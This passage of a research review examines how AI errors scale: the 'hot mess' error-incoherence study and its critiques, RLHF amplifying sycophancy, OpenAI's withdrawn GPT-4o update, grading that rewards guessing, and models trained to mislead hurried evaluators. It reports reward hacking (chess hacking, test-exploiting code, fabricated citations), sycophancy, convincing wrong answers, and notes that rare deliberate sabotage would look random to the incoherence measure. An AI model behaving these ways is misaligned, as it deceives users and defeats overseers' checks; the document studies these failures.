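In the last row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04, or 0.48. The last two systems are wrong equally often, but voting produces the right answer only for the one whose wrong answers are spread across the other options.

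Hägele and colleagues tested a gentler remedy, averaging the probabilities a model gives each option over several attempts. As theory predicts, averaging $E$ attempts divided the variance by $E$ and did not change the bias. For the last system in the table, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02, while squared bias would stay at 0.48. Neither remedy suits an agent whose actions are hard to undo, such as sending an email, because the agent cannot repeat the action and average the results.

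### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and software repairs from SWE-bench, which checks them with unit tests. The researchers also asked models about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question, about the number at which their estimates stabilized.

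In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

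*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even this result may come from the questions. A short argument might make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one could lead to any of them, whichever model is answering. The correlation would still hold, but the objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models erratic. Another of the study's own results also weakens that claim. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling.

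The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate across groups, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the researchers call that rise noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

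In a controlled experiment, researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias (systematic error) much faster than variance (random error), so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. But the training data always pointed to the correct target, so the experiment can't show what a larger network would do if its training pointed to a slightly wrong one.

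### Wrong answers that repeat

Systematic errors, however, need not become rarer as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters questions about science and trivia. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. In larger models, errors that varied were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. This fits the finding that errors on easy questions become more coherent with size.

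Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, are hard to detect. One common method flags an answer as doubtful when repeated attempts disagree, and it did about as well as guessing, or worse, on these errors. Training after the base model may contribute to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that when models with such training made confident factual errors, they repeated the same false claim in ten further attempts for 68.4% of the errors.

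Reasoning makes wrong answers rarer but more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without written reasoning, keeping size and training fixed. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA, it rose from 61% to 74%. The share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. These results are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' result on long reasoning, because that work compared long reasoning with short, while Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning.

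Asking several different models may help where asking one model repeatedly does not. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of this agreement must be chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options, but a panel of models can still share a systematic error.

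### From benchmark errors to misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The idea comes from an earlier essay by one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that many fears about superintelligent AI assume it would be "supercoherent", pursuing a single goal with great consistency, whereas people are intelligent and often inconsistent.

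RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, soon objected to this inference because error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance (random error), and doesn't measure the amount of bias (systematic error). Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.10 and 0.15. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 60%, although both kinds of error have fallen. It can also rise while bias grows. In the study's GPQA results, both bias and variance were higher on questions that took longer reasoning, but variance rose faster.

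The measure also behaves oddly for rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $q$ of its runs at one task, and the target is never to misbehave, then

$$\text{Error} = q, \qquad \text{Bias}^2 = q^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = q(1-q)$$

and error-incoherence is $1-q$. For the chess-hacking rates of 36% for o1-preview and 88% for o3, error-incoherence would be 64% and 12%. A model that deliberately sabotaged 1% of its runs would score 99%, however careful its planning. High error-incoherence therefore cannot rule out deliberate misbehaviour, especially when the misbehaviour is rare.

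RobertM also distinguished a lack of ability from an unwanted inclination. A weak model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias but is not pursuing a goal of its own. Most of the study's tasks measured ability, so bias on them is poor evidence about a model's goals. The safety questions come closer to measuring inclination, but they record only what models say they would do.

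Two of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The other apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the paper, arguing that a deceptive model would show bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. A model with high variance and very low bias would be safer, they said, because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. This reasoning applies only if the model acts on its goal every time, rather than waiting for a rare opportunity.

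David Johnston, another commenter, gave a better reason to take the evidence seriously. A highly capable system with the wrong objective should usually know which action serves that objective best, and would have little reason to choose at random. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system is not of this kind. But Johnston considered the study only "extremely weak evidence" that far more powerful systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming. That seems about right, given that the largest models in the size comparisons were far smaller than today's leading systems.

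### Why a faulty target matters more

Bias is also always measured against a target, and on SWE-bench the target is passing the unit tests. A program that passes by exploiting the tests therefore counts as having no error. If an agent produced the fake C compiler from the SpecBench study every time, its squared bias would be 0.03 against the visible tests and 1 against the hidden tests, and its variance would be zero on both.

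Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit and divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

$\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the average difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective. $\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the difference between the training objective and what the developers intended, so it includes both mistaken feedback and a reward model's errors in learning from good feedback. The researchers believe that $\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$ was negligible in their tasks, where the correct answers were known. They worry that, with a faulty objective, it would account for most of the error as greater capability drives variance and $\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ towards zero. In their revised blog post, they therefore advise worrying "relatively more about reward hacking". They did not test this prediction, since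 none of their experiments varied the quality of the objective.

If the argument is right, the deviations most likely to persist as models get larger are those that the feedback rewards. Sycophancy is an example. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, training pushes every attempt toward flattery, and a vote among the attempts will select a flattering answer.

A failure can also start out random and become systematic. If a coding model occasionally takes a shortcut by chance and the grader accepts it, reinforcement learning can make the model take it regularly.

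## What does a better model learn from feedback that is wrong in a consistent way?

A better model learns the mistake more accurately. If raters consistently favour flattery, a reward model that predicts their choices well must also score it higher. Even so, larger language models usually agree with users' factual mistakes less often than smaller ones, probably because they are more confident in the correct answers.

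### How a small preference becomes a large one

Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward that best fits these choices is higher for the flattering answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of flattery by $\exp(0.405/\beta)$, which is about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If a model flattered 10% of the time before training, its odds of flattery rise from 1 to 9 to about 6.4 to 1. It now flatters 86.5% of the time, far more often than the 60% of the time that raters preferred flattery.

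The result depends on how well the reward model has learned the raters' preference and on how strongly training optimises the reward. Before training, 10% of answers are flattering. The table gives the share after training.

| Preference the reward model has learned | Lead in reward | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none of it) | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% (half of it) | 0.201 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
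| 60% (all of it) | 0.405 | 46% | 86.5% | 99.7% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, an accurate reward model leads to nearly twice as much flattery as one that has learned half of the preference. A reward model could also exaggerate the preference, and then a more accurate one would reduce flattery. In both cases, the more accurate reward model brings the policy closer to what the feedback rewards.

### When training increases agreement

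Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In the notation used here, their result for one prompt is

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

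where $p$ is the probability of agreement before reinforcement learning and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Training increases agreement exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When optimisation is very weak, this reduces to a simpler condition: agreeing answers must have the higher average reward.

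A larger base model may end up less sycophantic than a smaller one trained on the same biased reward. If its firmer knowledge means that it almost never agrees with users who are wrong, then $p$ is close to zero, the factor $p(1-p)$ is small, and training has little agreement to amplify. The same 58-fold increase in odds that raises flattery from 10% to 86.5% raises it from 0.1% to only 5.5%.

Agreeing with the user can earn a lower average reward than correcting them, even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that all corrections score the same, that 90% of agreeing answers beat them in 60% of comparisons, and that the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But if reward differences are the log-odds of winning, its average reward relative to corrections is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. Training with a very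 strong penalty, such as $\beta=20$, would slightly reduce agreement. Training with $\beta=0.1$ would increase agreement, because strong optimisation gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, which here agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion or an "Are you sure?" from the user. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored these with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, while the factual answers scored higher on most. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not remove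 the bias.

These scores predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers had a second model write $N$ answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. However, the instructions to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, which the reward models may have been responding to.

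Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the flattery example, a $\lambda$ of 0.405 exactly cancels the lead, so the model continues to flatter 10% of the time. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should preserve most of what the feedback taught. The researchers proved that it is the closest but did not train a model with the penalty. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that recognises both a user's false belief and an answer that endorses it. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

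### How far raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested and traced part of it to human preference data. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Newer evidence suggests a weaker and less uniform preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers hired by Anthropic. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between the answers of two models. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

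| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Without the ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The 60% in the worked example is therefore a realistic rate of preference for agreement, but agreeing is often correct. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when the claim was factual and valid, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias depends on who gives the feedback and what the developers ask them to judge.

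If raters favour agreement mainly when the user is right, their feedback is sound, and a reward model that learns to favour all agreement has learned the wrong rule. A larger reward model that knows more facts could learn to favour agreement mainly when the user is right. Where raters reward agreement with invalid claims, as in Chatbot Arena, a larger reward model would learn to reward it too.

Feedback from a language model can have a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some with judges that emphasised one of 20 such values and others with judges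 that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points (39.9% versus 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

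It is also unclear whether users want more flattery than they already get. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. But in an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) found that people considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. Without that instruction, the chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial inclination than against it. Users may like some validation but dislike a lot of it, in which case their feedback would push a model towards moderate sycophancy.

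### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

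The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

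OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a preference for agreeable answers could raise the trial's results as well as the training reward. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called the decision "the wrong call".

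This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. The company does describe a large change in behaviour between two versions of GPT-4o, which it attributes to training after the base model and not to scale. The thumbs ratings also fit a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues have not tested. They expect more bias when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since someone whose question rests on a misconception may take a correction for an error.

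### Sycophancy and model size

Early studies found that larger models were more sycophantic. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models more often repeated a user's stated views. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models, up to 540 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions increased sycophancy further. Extra training on simple artificial examples, in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, reduced it. Much of this early work used questions about politics or philosophy that have no established answer.

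On factual questions, recent results mostly point the other way. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models about 42,600 questions with short, checkable answers. They then repeated each question with a user's opinion attached, in 21 phrasings. Larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and it levelled off after that.

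Every model was still less accurate after the user gave a wrong opinion. The most damaging phrasing was "We think the answer is X", which presented the opinion as shared and cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at finding the right answer when they started with a wrong answer and the user suggested a different wrong one.

On the hardest geography questions, models abandoned 43% of their initially correct answers, compared with 11% on the easiest. This is consistent with models being less likely to give in when they know the answer well, as the factor $p(1-p)$ suggests. A larger model may therefore still give in on questions near the limits of its knowledge.

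Smaller studies disagree. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance to sycophancy increased with size in five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, although the models came from several generations and were trained differently. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that most models that process both images and text became more sycophantic as their size increased.

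*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 wrong hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 of them and GPT-3.5 on none, perhaps because a weak model cannot construct an argument that leads to the suggested answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time. The two models differ in far more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence about scale, but it suggests that some forms of sycophancy require ability.

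On questions of taste, whether a model agrees with a user depends heavily on how the user asks. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions such as what to name a cat. In five of six model families, the newest releases agreed less when a user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, whereas the oldest releases agreed as much or more. But when a user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more than they did when asked neutrally, by 24 percentage points on average. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with the "right?" wording and 48 points more with the "I've settled on" wording. Newer models may have learned to resist one phrasing without becoming less inclined to agree.

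Parikh also tested four open models at successive training stages and found that all four responded more to a stated preference after further training than they did as base models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training raised the effect from 19 to 42 points without changing the model's size. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. The recent evidence suggests that size helps a model stick to facts it knows, but that its readiness to agree about everything else depends more on later training.

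### Grading that rewards guessing

Automatic grading can also be wrong in a consistent way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is never worse, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually follows the same rule.

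Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Grading that gives one point for each correct answer and none for anything else scores the first model at 70 and the second at 76. Training on those scores would favour the second model, even though a developer who wants an honest assistant would prefer the first.

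Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, or $p > t$. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point when $t$ is 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. At 75%, the first model in the example still scores 70 points, while the second scores 76 − 72, or 4.

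A larger model knows more, so it has fewer occasions to guess, but right-or-wrong grading gives it the same reason to guess whenever it is unsure. The penalty changes that incentive without changing the model's size, but it works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood would still answer. The right threshold $t$ also depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer, so Kalai and colleagues recommend stating $t$ in the question's instructions.

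### Biased feedback and weak feedback

With enough data, a model can learn the right answer from feedback that favours it only slightly, but more data cannot correct feedback that favours the wrong answer. A theorem in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) is worded in a way that confuses these two cases. The working paper describes simulations but reports no results from them.

Gaikwad imagines that feedback is unreliable on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, called hard prompts, and that the truth about them is one of two possibilities, or worlds. The better answer to a hard prompt in one world is the worse answer in the other. A learner sees $n$ labels, each recording which of two answers a rater preferred, and must choose a policy. The theorem states that in the worse of the two worlds, the learner's expected loss is at least

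$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp\big(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\big), \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of mistaking one world for the other and $\varepsilon$ is how far the labels on hard prompts are from an even split. The formula suggests that the loss can shrink exponentially as labels accumulate.

However, the paper's stated assumption is that labels favour the truly better answer with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the second. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and answer A is better in the first world and answer B in the second.

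| Assumption about labels | World | Better answer | Labels that choose the better answer | Labels that choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As worded | First | A | 60% | 60% |
| As worded | Second | B | 40% | 60% |
| Weak but right on average | First | A | 60% | 60% |
| Weak but right on average | Second | B | 60% | 40% |

Under the assumption as worded, 60% of labels favor A in both worlds. The proof treats each label as though it showed whether the better answer was chosen, but it shows only which answer was chosen, so no number of labels can separate the worlds. If a mistake in either direction gives a loss of $\gamma$, the worst-case expected loss never falls below $\gamma/2$. The printed inequality is still true, because $\gamma/2$ is larger than the bound, but the exponential decay does not follow.

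Gaikwad also claims that a learner with a detector that flags the hard prompts can solve the problem by collecting labels on those prompts and following the majority. Under the assumption as worded, this fails too, because the majority chooses A in both worlds and the detector does not show whether the majority is right.

If labels instead slightly favour the better answer in both worlds, the proof works. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, about 230 labels on hard prompts are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of $\gamma$. If 5% of prompts are hard, collecting that many labels takes about 4,600 prompts. Scale helps when feedback is weak but unbiased, as it is here, because more labels average out the noise and a strong model can sometimes correct weak labels. When feedback is biased, more labels only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer, but a check from outside the feedback does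 help. In this simple model, one verdict known to be correct on a hard prompt would show which world is real.

Real feedback contains both random and consistent errors, and developers often cannot tell which they are seeing. Agreement between raters does not settle the question, because raters who share a bias also agree. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress might change what raters reward. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction, and the errors would not average out. The researchers do not yet have data on whether this happens.

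### When raters disagree

Sometimes raters disagree because they want different things, and neither group is mistaken. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that better training within RLHF cannot remove it.

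Suppose that 60% of people always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. The comparisons look the same as if every person preferred brief answers 60% of the time, so the reward model scores brief answers 0.405 higher. If the policy starts by giving both kinds equally often, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 makes 98% of its answers brief, and the 40% who prefer detailed answers almost never get them. A larger reward model would estimate the 60% more precisely but produce the same result.

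Several studies that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review support treating such disagreement as information. For example, raters' beliefs and identities influence which comments they label as toxic. On subjective tasks, models that preserve individual raters' views can outperform models trained on the majority's. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference" among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

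It is hard to say how large the gap is for these questions. Developers who have decided how the model should answer can measure its answers against that decision, whatever the raters prefer. But if they only meant to give people what they want, there is no single intended answer to compare with.

Adapting a model to each user can bring sycophancy back, even though it looks like the natural remedy and larger models may be better at inferring what a person wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. A model that adapts to a user's tastes may also adapt to the user's errors, unless its developers decide where it should follow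 the user and train it to make that distinction.

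## What happens when a model's work exceeds what its evaluators can check?

When evaluators cannot check a model's work, training rewards answers that look right to them, and the model may learn to make convincing errors. But strong models often outperform the weak supervisors whose labels they learn from, though the improvement is smallest in reward modelling, which RLHF depends on. Stronger AI graders extend what developers can check, but they tend to make the same errors as the models they grade.

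Evaluators who want the right answer can fail to recognise it when the work is too hard for them to check. This problem differs from rater bias, such as a taste for flattery, which would persist even if raters had unlimited time. A lawyer who approves a memo that cites an invented case would reject it after looking the case up. More time, expertise or better tools would change this kind of feedback, but they are expensive, and for the hardest work they may not exist.

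### Two ways to win approval

Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability $c$, and that an evaluator approves correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. The share of answers that win approval is

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Training that raises $A$ can make the model right more often, which raises $c$, or make its wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. If $c$ is 50%, $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 40%, raising $c$ by ten percentage points adds 4 points of approval, while raising $f$ by ten points adds 5. If $f$ rises to 65%, raising $c$ by ten points adds only 1.5. So the more convincing the model's errors become, the less approval it gains from being right. If the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong at all, $t$ equals $f$ and greater accuracy does not raise approval.

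A stronger model has fewer errors to disguise on any given task, but $t$ and $f$ may be closer together on the harder work that people give it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People would be unable to judge reliably whether such code was safe to run or did what the user wanted.

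In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automation, while human time limits how cheaply people can verify the result. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The growing difference between the two costs is part of their model, and they did not measure it. The difference matters less where a program can do the checking, as with a formal proof.

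An answer with fabricated citations can look right when nobody checks them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

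Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". Before the experiment, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The models might also have been following the instruction to cite something. Newer models fabricate less, and Naboulsi cites earlier findings that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

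### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The full passages average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve coding problems.

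The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers found that people usually tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

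The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
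|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely changed after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly more time on the post-RLHF outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their errors. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

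As a check, the researchers also trained models on the true measure of correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their findings considerably weaken the main result. The training program had cut each story to about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. In the rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

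When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but still truncated the stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the general reward model's training, did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and only partly checked the programming task. The training program for that task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

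Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, since hurried people cannot check long documents either. That may justify using a reward model that has not seen the story, but not hiding most of the story from the policy. A policy that cannot find the right answer can increase its approval only by arguing more persuasively, which raises $f$ in the equation above while $c$ stays the same.

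For more capable models, the most important case is one where the policy can find the answer but the grader cannot. Neither study tested this on the reading task. In the original experiment, neither the policy nor the grader was given the full story, and in the corrected one, both were. The evaluators' higher error rates still show that optimisation can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, but not how often this happens when the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly.

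### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The strongest reason to expect scale to help comes from experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a strong base model may already know how to do a task, so that a weak supervisor needs only to indicate which task is wanted. To test this, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

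$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{weak labels}} - s_{\text{supervisor}}}{s_{\text{correct labels}} - s_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

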